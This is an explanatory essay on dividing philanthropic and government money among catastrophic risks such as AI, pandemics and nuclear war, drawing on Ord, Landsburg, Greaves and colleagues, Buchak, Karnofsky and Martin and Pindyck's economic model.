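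Learning more before committing can be worth a lot. The value of information is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision. Suppose there are two dangers, each with a probability of 5%, and $1 billion would halve the probability of one, but no amount of money would affect the other. Nobody knows which is which.

- A funder who puts the whole $1 billion on one of them has an even chance of removing 2.5 points, an expected reduction of 1.25.
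- Equal shares are certain to put $500 million on the right danger, which removes about 1.46 points.
- A $100 million study that identifies the right danger leaves $900 million to spend on it, which removes about 2.32 points.

The study would be worth buying for up to half the budget, since dividing the budget equally wastes that much. It would be worth nothing if its result could not change how the money is divided. Small grants to several fields can serve the same purpose as a study, and *Philanthropic diversification* mentions that active donors find it easier to get information about the charities they support. A donor can also save the money and give it later with better knowledge, although that fails if the catastrophe comes first.

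### When dangers are correlated

The product formula assumes that the dangers are independent. The table shows what happens to dangers of 10% and 1% if they are not.

| How the dangers are related | Combined risk | Points removed by ending the larger | Points removed by ending the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never strike in the same possible future | 11% | 10 | 1 |
| They are independent | 10.9% | 9.9 | 0.9 |
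| The smaller strikes only in futures where the larger does too | 10% | 9 | 0 |

Positive correlation therefore strengthens the case for concentrating on the larger danger. In the last row, eliminating the smaller danger saves nobody, because the larger one would have destroyed humanity anyway.

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, says Ord expects most pairs of risks to be somewhat positively correlated. He suggests checking a conclusion under all three assumptions in the table. The notes question whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably, but the check doesn't require an estimate. If one danger ranks first in every row, the correlation doesn't affect the choice.

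Correlation often comes from a shared cause. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century would disappear if we could rule out war between great powers. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of treating AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate causes. The objection is fair, because a model that lists only final catastrophes leaves out the value of preventing a war that would make several of them more likely. Including that value does not require a new theory, since a funder can still compare how much each project lowers the combined risk.

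### One cause for a small donor

The economist Steven Landsburg's argument for giving to a single charity, which Econlib dates to 1997, uses the same reasoning about the next dollar. Suppose three charities already have x, y and z dollars, and a donor with a fixed sum adds Δx, Δy and Δz. The donor wants to maximise some measure of the good done, U(x + Δx, y + Δy, z + Δz). If the gifts are small compared with what the charities already have, U rises by approximately

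U₁Δx + U₂Δy + U₃Δz

where U₁ is the good that one more dollar does at the first charity, and so on. This sum is highest when the whole gift goes to the charity where a dollar does most. In the example with dangers of 10% and 1%, a gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the cost of one halving. After the gift, the larger danger is still almost exactly ten times as good a target as the smaller.

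Landsburg tests the case for splitting donations with an example. A donor plans to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then learns that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Few people would skip their own gift to CARE as a result. But if a stranger's $100 does not make CARE a lower priority, neither does the donor's own $100, so having given to CARE today is no reason to switch to the American Cancer Society tomorrow.

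*The one charity theorem*, a short proof, gives two conditions under which a donor does the most good by giving to a single charity: the gift is small, and the benefits change smoothly as money comes in. A charity that needs an exact sum to reach a goal seems to break the second condition. But donors rarely know how much others will give, so they can't tell whose gift will complete the sum, and the expected benefit still changes smoothly. Uncertainty about which charity is best doesn't justify splitting the gift either, because the donor can use the best available estimate.

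A foundation with $10 billion for the two dangers would not meet the first condition, because spreading becomes better after its first $3.3 billion.

Small donors who all act alike may not meet this condition either. If 400,000 people each gave $10,000 to the larger danger, the total would be $4 billion, and the last $700 million would have done more good divided between the two dangers. Donors who can see the running total can start funding the smaller danger too when it reaches $3.3 billion. Donors who must all give at once could each send about 8% of their gift to the smaller danger. Landsburg's argument applies to each donor given what the others do, so it doesn't show that a whole movement should fund one cause.

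The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, raises the problem of new information. A donor gives a year's budget of $1,000 to cancer research in January, and then an earthquake in Honduras leaves people starving. The donor now thinks the victims need the money more but has nothing left to give. This is a reason to hold some money back, or to send the next gift to Honduras, but not to divide the January gift between two charities.

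Salmon also denies that the budget is fixed, since many people find it easier to give $50 to each of three charities than $150 to one. If someone would give $150 split equally among three charities but only $100 to a single charity, splitting does more good as long as a dollar to the second charity and a dollar to the third together achieve more than a dollar to the first. This argument is about what leads people to give more, so it doesn't affect Landsburg's advice on how to divide a given sum.

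### Ord's ideal portfolio

Ord asks where extra resources would most reduce total existential risk. He proposes estimating how the whole world should ideally divide its resources among the risks and comparing that with how it divides them now. Each person or group should then help move the actual portfolio towards the ideal one. Small groups will usually do best by working on a single risk, as Landsburg's argument suggests.

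The best danger for a small group to work on may not be the one that started out largest. In the earlier example, two dangers begin at 10% and 1%, and each $1 billion spent on either one halves it. If the world has already spent $6.6 billion on the first and $0.4 billion on the second, the first has fallen to about 0.1% and the second to about 0.76%. The next dollar then does about seven times as much good if it is spent on the second.

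With logarithmic returns, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to the ratio between the ideal and the actual amount, so the biggest shortfall in dollars is not always the most urgent. A danger that should get $20 billion and gets $18 billion is $2 billion short. Another that should get $60 million and gets $10 million is only $50 million short, but the next dollar does more than five times as much good there.

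Ord proposes a principle of proportionality for estimating the ideal portfolio. When risks are equally tractable, or when we have no idea which is more tractable, each should get resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. He credits the point to Cotton-Barratt, whose essay on logarithmic returns contains a similar rule for problems of known benefit but unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt called his rule a conjecture and did not analyse it.

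Proportional shares are best if returns are logarithmic and the dangers are equally tractable. But if each $1 billion spent on a danger halves its risk, proportional shares of the $10 billion leave a combined risk of 0.55%, compared with 0.34% for equal shares and 0.20% for the best division. The principle therefore requires a particular curve of diminishing returns as well as equal tractability.

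### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Ord compares risks with a framework that many people in effective altruism use, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It breaks the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

- Importance is the good done by solving a given percentage of a problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
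- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar represents.

When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per dollar. Suppose one catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and receives $1 billion a year in funding, while another has a 1% chance and receives $10 million. Assume also that each 1% increase in funding cuts the probability of either by 0.1% of its current value. An extra $1 million would raise funding for the first by 0.1% and lower its probability by 0.001 percentage points. The same money would raise funding for the second by 10% and lower its probability by 0.01 points. The second is therefore ten times as good a target, because it is a tenth as likely but receives a hundredth of the funding.

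Critics of *The Precipice* object that Ord spends much of the book estimating probabilities, which bear on importance, and very little on tractability. He acknowledges that probabilities alone cannot set priorities, but his principle of proportionality lets him proceed without estimates of tractability. Some dangers probably do differ in tractability. Much of the work against engineered pandemics consists of known engineering and regulation, whereas researchers disagree about how a loss of control over AI would unfold. In the two-danger example, making the smaller danger ten times cheaper to halve cancelled a tenfold difference in probability.

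Ord suggests in a note that importance and tractability may be linked. If a given effort changes the odds of a catastrophe by a fixed factor, it reduces the probability most for risks in the middle of the probability range. Halving the odds takes a 50% risk down to 33%, a 1% risk to about 0.5% and a 99% risk to about 98%. Assuming a fixed factor is a reasonable starting guess when nothing else is known, but it doesn't help identify which dangers are unusually easy or hard to reduce.

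The critical notes on the chapter also question how the framework measures neglectedness. By this measure, two pandemic projects that each cost $1 million reduce neglectedness equally, even if one of them achieves nothing. The notes add that disasters short of an existential catastrophe should count too.

The framework also has no agreed place for Ord's other considerations, such as whether a risk is soon, sudden or "sharp", meaning without smaller warning disasters. Ord does not explain how to weigh these against each other, so one person might favour work on AI because its risk is sharp, while another might favour work on nuclear war because it could happen tomorrow. These considerations can sometimes enter the calculation as changes in tractability, because a danger that gives warnings will probably attract more money and better ideas before it is too late, leaving less for today's donors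 to add.

More fundamentally, nobody can observe how much a project reduces the risk of an event that has never happened. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks whether such deep uncertainty calls for a different approach that relies less on prediction and more on diversification and resilience. Multiplying three poor estimates does give a poor result, but a funder who chooses resilience also assumes that it will reduce risk more per dollar than the alternatives, and so still needs some estimate of its effect.

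## Risk aversion and rival worldviews as reasons to spread

A funder who cares only about expected value spreads money across causes because returns diminish, but this gives a small donor little reason to do the same. Many small donors still split their giving, and they often explain that backing a single cause is too risky, like putting all their savings into one company. Whether this is a good reason depends on which risk they want to avoid.

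### A bad world or a wasted gift

Some people are averse to a bad state of the world, whoever causes it. Others are averse to the chance that their own contribution achieves nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this second attitude difference-making risk aversion.

Suppose a donor can support two equally promising projects, each with an independent 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting a gift between them, rather than giving it all to one, cuts the chance that it achieves nothing from 50% to 25% without changing the expected good. Splitting therefore appeals to donors who worry about their own record.

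Aversion to a bad world, by contrast, gives no extra reason to spread money among extinction risks if the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction. Someone who dreads extinction and someone who is neutral about risk both want the highest chance of survival, so they will divide a budget in the same way.

Risk aversion does matter when dangers differ in severity. A 1% chance of losing 100 units and a 10% chance of losing 10 units have the same expected loss, but someone averse to bad outcomes would rather remove the first. Risk aversion also matters if survival could turn out terribly. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen objects to an argument that we should choose cautiously on behalf of future people, and that this caution makes preventing extinction less attractive because a surviving humanity would face serious risks. If that argument were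 sound, aversion to a bad world could count against work on every extinction risk.

### The coin toss

In a case adapted from Greaves and colleagues, a fair coin determines how good the world will be, and a donor can give to charity A, give to charity B, or do nothing.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
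| Give to A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give to B | 11 | 21 | 1 | 21 |

Charity A adds 10 units whichever way a coin lands. Charity B adds either 1 or 21, depending on the coin, for an average of 11. A donor who strongly dislikes the risk of adding only 1 may still choose A. For example, if the donor's satisfaction is the square root of the difference made, it is 3.16 with A and averages 2.79 with B.

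Yet B is better for the world, because it leads to 11 or 21 with equal chances, while A leads to 10 or 20. B is A with the two results swapped and one unit added to each. The donor undervalues B because the comparison with doing nothing leaves out that B does most of its good when the world would otherwise be at its worst.

B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. For instance, B is certain to reach 11, while A has only a 50% chance. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person would never prefer a dominated option, so a preference for A must come from something other than benevolence.

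### How cautious donors defeat one another

The problem gets worse when several people reason this way. In another of their examples, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, a tenth of a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if one donor's risky project fails, the other's is certain to succeed.

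Each donor looks at his own likely contribution and chooses the safe project. Together they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. Benevolent people can also end up with a poor joint result because they disagree about the facts, misjudge each other's plans or cannot communicate, but none of these problems applies to Rio and Renzo. If people share the same probabilities and all maximise the same expected value, nobody can improve on the best joint plan by changing their own part. Rio and Renzo, however, would each rather abandon their best joint plan and return to the safe project. Greaves and colleagues concede that this argument against difference-making preferences is not conclusive, since someone could deny that benevolence has to work well in groups.

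Two foundations with rival theories about how a catastrophe will happen are in much the same position as Rio and Renzo. If each funds work based on its own theory, society's portfolio is well spread even though neither foundation's is. Humanity then has some protection whichever theory is right, although one foundation will have wasted its money. If both foundations insist on having something to show for their efforts, they may instead choose modest projects that help a little under either theory.

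### Defences of making a difference

*Causes and uncertainty*, the first article in a series by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes aversion to making no difference as common and underexplored. Researchers there have defended this aversion in several ways.

One practical defence is that donors usually know far more about what their gift will do than about how good the whole world will be, so looking only at the gift's effect may be a sensible shortcut. The shortcut can fail, as in the coin toss, but a donor who knows about such cases could watch for them.

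Another defence of the attitude is that it need not be vain. Suppose a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects because there is a 1% chance that insects can feel. An onlooker whose own record is not at stake might still object that the money will almost certainly do nothing. Someone might likewise hate for humanity to devote all its resources to a catastrophe that was never going to happen. This is a real reason to spread effort among several catastrophes, because it concerns what humanity achieves as a whole. However, Greaves and colleagues point out that if Rio and Renzo cared about the difference they make together, they would both choose the risky project. There is also no obvious reason to stop at a group of two, and once the group includes everyone, the attitude looks much like ordinary benevolence.

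The remaining defences appeal to common moral intuitions. People blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who happens to get home safely, which suggests that they care about results as well as risks. Many people also think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one with the same total happiness in the reverse order, so perhaps improvement has value of its own. These intuitions may explain why people want their gifts to have visible effects. But they are weak grounds for letting the world become worse in order to be sure that one's own gift improved it. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that we should reject risk aversion altogether when other people's welfare is at stake.

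In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is somewhat sympathetic to difference-making but thinks the usual version favours inaction. Suppose a tornado will strike in one of two equally likely futures, and a donor's action would only switch which one. The chance of a tornado stays the same, but the donor gives the possible harm from acting more weight than the equal possible benefit. Almost any large project could have such side effects, so this attitude can favour doing nothing about any catastrophe.

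One of St Jules's fixes ranks each option's results from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin toss, doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 11 and 21. B now makes a difference of 11 in both cases, so it beats A. St Jules admits that this loses some of the original appeal, because the donor is no longer asking what the gift would change in each possible future.

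### What counts as a difference

A gift towards preventing extinction might have a one in a billion chance of saving humanity. Splitting it between two extinction risks leaves that chance about the same, because each half of the money has roughly half the chance of success. Donors who count only catastrophes actually averted therefore gain nothing by supporting two causes instead of one. Their attitude is a reason to give up on existential risk altogether and pay for something like malaria nets.

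Donors have more reason to spread their money if they count any reduction in risk as making a difference, even when the catastrophe would never have happened. They could fund one project on laboratory leaks and another on nuclear accidents. If the projects can fail independently, funding both gives donors a better chance of reducing at least one risk than funding either alone.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* models both ways of counting. When only averted catastrophes count, even slight difference-making risk aversion makes the riskier existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing, because they might backfire. The report illustrates the threshold in one of its models with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble if the chance were above 1%. Someone who insisted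 on at least 3% would not fund any of the existential-risk projects in the model. When any reduction in risk counts, projects that are likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire can still do well.

These results depend heavily on assumptions about projects whose effects nobody has measured. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a commentary on the series, argues that more research would be needed to show that reducing existential risk shouldn't be effective altruism's top priority.

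### Buchak on caution in giving

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which a cautious person can reasonably give extra weight to bad results. An option's value is the value of its worst result plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. In an ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability of getting at least that improvement. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of that probability.

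Buchak applies this to a donor with $200 to give to either or both of two charities. Each $100 does one unit of good if the charity's approach is poor and two units if it is sound. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound. Giving the full $200 to one charity does two or four units of good, and a cautious donor who squares the probabilities values it at 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 2.5. The value of splitting the money depends on how the two approaches are related.

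| How the approaches are related | All to one charity | $100 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both are sound or neither is | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| They are independent | 2.5 | 2.63 |
| Exactly one is sound | 2.5 | 3 |

The ordinary expected value is 3 in every case, so a risk-neutral donor would have no preference. A risk-averse donor gains most by splitting money between approaches based on opposing theories.

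The table assumes that nothing else is uncertain. In practice, one charity may protect people against an existing danger, and a cautious donor should then give it everything. If everyone else is backing the first charity, a cautious donor should give everything to the second, because that hedges the donors' combined giving. The argument for splitting is therefore stronger for a government, or for all donors together, than for one person adding a little to what others give.

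Buchak also compares three programmes with the same expected value. The first does a modest amount of good almost for certain, the second makes a terrible event slightly less likely, and the third makes a wonderful event slightly more likely. Someone cautious about how the world turns out should choose the second, because it helps in the worst cases. A wish to avoid bad outcomes is therefore no reason to prefer malaria nets to preventing catastrophes, though an aversion to unknown odds could be one.

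### When the odds themselves are unknown

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles with known odds. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If the prize is $100 and someone thinks the chance of winning with the second urn is between 40% and 60%, that bet is worth between $40 and $60. If they give the lower figure three times as much weight as the higher one, they value the bet at $45, compared with $50 for the first urn.

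This attitude favours splitting money between projects when one project's estimated chance of success is high wherever the other's is low. Suppose that, according to one scientific model, a project against pandemics has a 75% chance of working and a project against nuclear war has a 25% chance, while a rival model reverses the figures. If the funder puts everything into one project, the average chance of success is anywhere from 25% to 75%. An equal split makes it 50% under both models, which removes the ambiguity. But if both projects could have a 25% chance at the same time, a split does not improve the worst case.

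Ambiguity aversion about the difference a donor makes can favour giving to ordinary charity over reducing existential risk. Greaves and colleagues note that studies of global health programmes give good evidence about their effects, whereas estimates for work on human-made extinction risks involve far more guesswork. They regard the estimates for asteroids as much better constrained. A donor who dislikes guesswork but still wants to prevent extinction might therefore fund work on asteroids rather than AI, even though asteroids may be much less likely to destroy humanity.

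Ambiguity aversion about the state of the world has no such clear effect. Humanity's chance of survival is already very uncertain, and we have no general reason to think that trying to improve it makes it more uncertain. Donors who are averse to ambiguity about their own impact can also work against one another, much as Rio and Renzo do.

### Worldview diversification

Large funders have another reason to spread their giving, because rival worldviews favour different causes. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains the approach of Open Philanthropy, an American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, helping farm animals or reducing global catastrophic risks. Under worldview diversification, a funder divides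 its budget among several worldviews and spends each share by that worldview's standards.

Karnofsky begins with the case against his own policy. By his estimates, malaria nets could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against battery cages could spare over 200 hens per dollar. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good as the nets if hens' lives are as valuable as humans', and none if hens don't matter. With differences that large, even a 1% chance that a worldview is right could justify giving all the money to the causes it favors. Karnofsky also accepts that a foundation has less reason than an investor to fear failure, because achieving nothing does not bankrupt it.

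Karnofsky's first reply is based on diminishing returns. Suppose ten times the money does only twice the good, and one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. If an equal share of the budget does one unit of good in each ordinary worldview, dividing the budget equally does 5 + 9, or 14 units. Giving everything to the best worldview does 10. Concentrating does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and the disagreement about hens is far larger than ninefold. Karnofsky says the argument holds only when worldviews have similar expected value. He thinks they often do, given how much his own reasoning might have missed.

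Karnofsky's next reply works even if the worldviews can't be compared. People with different values, negotiating before any of them knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money must support the others' causes too, up to the point where returns diminish. In his rough figures, the rich person would lose half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while everyone else would gain far more. This is an attractive rule of fairness, but nobody has made such an agreement, and it's unclear who should be party to it. For example, if believers in animal welfare split into two schools, it's unclear whether they should get two shares.

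Karnofsky's practical reasons are easier to accept. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can change direction if its views change, and can advise donors who have other priorities. But each new programme takes staff and attention from the others.

Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) proposed dividing the organization's money into "buckets" for different worldviews. Each bucket's size would depend on how plausible the worldview seemed, how much was at stake if it was right, and possible fairness agreements between worldviews. These criteria can conflict, because allocating by stakes could give nearly everything to a worldview that counts trillions of future people, an outcome the fairness agreements are meant to prevent.

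Worldview diversification also offers limited help in choosing among existential risks. In Karnofsky's examples, reducing global catastrophic risks is a single worldview. Dividing money among worldviews keeps farm animals and the global poor from losing all their funding to existential risk, but it doesn't determine how to divide the catastrophe budget between AI and nuclear war. A funder could treat the belief that powerful AI will arrive soon as a separate worldview, but giving every disputed forecast a guaranteed share would spread the money very thinly.

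Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* defends spreading large sums across worldviews, but says it can make sense for smaller donors and those with stronger convictions to focus on one area.

### How funders have divided their money

Coefficient Giving has recently increased its spending on two catastrophic risks very quickly, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

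| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

AI received between five and six times as much funding as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, although the gap in dollars roughly doubled in 2025. In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human aims.

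The funder says AI is urgent mainly because AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. But only one of its AI teams plans specifically for an early arrival. The others hedge across different dates, and the funder thinks most of its AI work would be worthwhile even if progress were slow.

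Coefficient Giving has also continued to divide money among worldviews. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, so the AI work in the table accounted for about a third of the total and biosecurity for about 6 per cent. GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the global poor, says that Coefficient Giving's board set aside money for its recommendations in 2026. Spending on farm animals is also growing.

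Nuclear security has fared worse with private donors. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest private funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave after a final round of grants because it saw no clear path to its main goal. If returns to funding are logarithmic, halving a field's funding doubles the value of the next dollar. But that assumes the remaining projects work, which MacArthur had come to doubt. Its departure therefore gives other donors a reason to reconsider nuclear security, though it does not by itself show that they should fund it.

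80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, went further than Coefficient Giving and narrowed its main focus to AI in 2025. It saw a substantial chance that AI would match human abilities across most kinds of work within about five years, and it thought too few people were working on the dangers. It kept its existing advice on other problems online. Specialising makes sense for an organisation with a small staff if the forecast is right and other groups cover the other dangers. But if many advisers act on the same forecast, fields such as nuclear security may attract fewer recruits.

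### Hedging with investments

A funder that doesn't want to spend everything now can choose investments that pay off when its money is most needed. This is called mission hedging. A foundation concerned about climate change might hold shares in oil companies, because if oil use grows faster than expected, the foundation will have more money to deal with the consequences.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for AI safety, and rapid and slow progress in AI are equally likely. Ordinary investments would leave it with $100 million in either case. Shares in AI companies would be worth $160 million if progress were rapid and $30 million if it were slow, an average of $95 million. But if each dollar does three times as much good when progress is rapid, the AI shares are the better choice. If a dollar spent under slow progress does one unit of good, the shares would fund an average of 255 million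 units, compared with 200 million for the ordinary investments.

Something similar is happening without anyone planning it. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, so more money may become available as the danger from AI grows.

For extinction risks, the hedge works only if the investments rise well before the catastrophe, leaving enough time to spend the proceeds. Few assets would rise early enough before an engineered pandemic, since a vaccine maker's shares are likely to jump only after people fall ill, and no market tracks the risk of an asteroid impact. AI shares do rise with progress in AI, but training researchers takes time even when there is money to fund it. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. If the danger may be only a few years away, a foundation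 that waits for its AI shares to rise could have too little time to use the gains.

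## An economic model of several catastrophes at once

A foundation divides a fixed sum, but a government can raise taxes, so it also has to decide how much its citizens should give up in total. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, in which a project goes ahead if its benefits exceed its costs. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this test can fail when a society faces several large catastrophes. Even if every project passes by itself, people may be worse off if the government carries out all of them.

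In the model, the benefit of a project is society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up to avert a given catastrophe. The cost is the share the project takes as a permanent tax. If willingness to pay is 10% and the tax is 4%, the project passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

In the simplest example, consumption today is 1, and two catastrophes are certain to strike at a later date unless someone averts them. Each halves consumption at that date, so it will be 1/4 if both strike, 1/2 if one does and 1 if neither does. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, and total welfare is the sum for the two dates. Welfare is always negative, but only the ranking of outcomes matters. It rises towards zero as consumption grows and falls steeply as consumption approaches zero.

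Doing nothing gives a total utility of −1 − 4, or −5. Averting one catastrophe at no cost would give −1 − 2, or −3. A tax that takes a share w of consumption at both dates divides total utility by 1 − w, so people break even when −3/(1 − w) = −5, which makes w 40%. By the same method, people would pay up to 60% to avert both. If only one of the catastrophes existed, they would pay up to 33% to avert it.

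The second catastrophe thus raises willingness to pay for averting the first from 33% to 40%. Economists call this the effect of background risk, the other dangers that remain when one is reduced. People who expect to be poor value each remaining unit of consumption more, so they will pay more to protect it. But willingness to pay for averting both is 60% rather than 80%, because people who have already given up a lot feel each further sacrifice more.

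Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Both projects pass the ordinary test, since 35% is less than 40%.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

It is best to avert exactly one catastrophe, and since they are identical it doesn't matter which. The second project would raise later consumption by about 0.1 but lower today's by more than 0.2. In Martin and Pindyck's terms, people who had given up 40% for the first project would give up at most a third of the remainder for the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

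### The general rule

In the full model, each type of catastrophe strikes at random, possibly more than once, with its own average frequency. Every strike permanently removes a random fraction of consumption, which otherwise grows at a steady rate. The number η represents risk aversion and sets how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as people become poorer. When consumption halves, an extra unit becomes worth 2^η times as much, which is four times if η is 2, as in the two-period example, and 16 times if η is 4.

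Martin and Pindyck prove that a society should avert the set S of dangers that gives the highest value of

(1 + ΣBᵢ) / Π(1 + Kᵢ)

where Σ adds up the benefits of all the projects in the set and Π multiplies their costs together. Both are in units of welfare rather than money. Kᵢ is the proportional loss of welfare from paying for project i, and Bᵢ is the largest proportional loss that people would accept in exchange for averting danger i. If the tax is τ and willingness to pay is w, then K is (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1 and B is (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1. With an η of 2, for example, a 20% tax gives a K of 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. Doing nothing scores 1, and a score of 1.41 is as good as a permanent 41% rise in consumption.

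Benefits add because of the way catastrophes affect welfare in the model. Welfare is proportional to −1/D, where

D = δ + (η − 1)g − (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

Here δ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate, and each L is the burden of one danger, which depends on how often it strikes and how much harm it does. Averting a danger adds its L back to D, whatever else the society has averted. B is that danger's L divided by the value of D before any project. Background risk makes every B larger because each extra danger makes D smaller.

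Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what the other taxes leave. Two taxes of 20% leave 64% of consumption. Their combined K is 1.25 × 1.25 − 1, or 0.56, which is more than twice the K of 0.25 for one tax.

Suppose a society faces many identical dangers, each with a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Averting the first raises the top of the fraction from 1 to 1.6, an increase of 60%. Averting the second raises it to 2.2, an increase of 38%. The third adds 27% and the fourth 21%, but each one averted also raises the bottom by 25%. The society should therefore avert three of the dangers and leave the rest, although the fourth has the same cost and benefit as the first.

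Averting one danger raises the standard that the next must meet. If a society is going to avert danger 1, danger 2 is worth averting only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3, people would pay 60% of consumption to avert the first danger alone or 20% to avert the second alone, and averting the second costs 10%. After paying 60% for the first, however, people would give up only 4.3% of what remained to avert the second. This is less than the 10% it costs, so averting the second is no longer worthwhile.

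### When the best single choice is a mistake

Martin and Pindyck show that dealing with the most pressing danger first and then deciding about the others can be a mistake, even with only three dangers. In their example, averting the first danger costs a third of consumption, and people would pay half. Averting either of the others costs 20%, and people would pay 37.5%. With an η of 2, the first danger has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, while each of the others has a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25.

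| Dangers averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Second only | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First only | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 | 1.37 |
| First and second | 2.6 / 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 / 1.56 | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one danger should choose the first. If it then adds the second, it reaches a score of 1.39 and stops, because adding the third would lower the score. It therefore misses the best plan, which is to avert the second and third but not the first. Averting the first takes so much consumption that it weakens the case for averting the other two.

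There is no simple shortcut to finding the best set of dangers to avert. With seven dangers, a government has 128 combinations to compare, and each further danger doubles the number. Some rules narrow the search. A government should never avert a danger when the cost is at least as high as the willingness to pay. If one danger belongs in the best set, so does any other that has a larger benefit and a lower cost. And if risk aversion is high enough, a society should avert only one danger, because people already made poorer by the first tax can't bear a second.

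Real projects usually reduce a danger rather than remove it. The same method applies to them, because in the model, cutting a catastrophe's frequency by a fraction p gives p times the benefit B of averting it completely. If removing the last part of a danger costs no more than removing the first, a government should generally avert each danger completely or not at all, with at most one exception. If the first reductions cost almost nothing and the last are prohibitively expensive, it should reduce every danger a little.

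Allowing partial reduction can also change which danger takes priority. In a footnote, Martin and Pindyck consider one danger with a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and another with a B of 36 and a K of 4. A government that must avert each danger completely or not at all should avert only the second. If it can reduce them partly, it should avert the first completely and reduce the second by 37%.

### Seven catastrophes and rough numbers

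Martin and Pindyck illustrate the method with seven catastrophes. In the last two columns, the percentage is society's willingness to pay to avert that catastrophe, and the word after it is the recommendation based on the formula.

| Danger | Average gap between strikes | Consumption lost per strike | Cost of averting | With η = 2 | With η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
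| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

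All seven projects pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion. With an η of 2, however, society should not avert climate change or earthquakes. People would pay almost the same share to avert a climate catastrophe as to avert bioterrorism, but the climate project costs more. Its ratio of B to K is about 1.2, below the minimum of 1.45 that a further project needs once society has averted the five dangers marked "avert".

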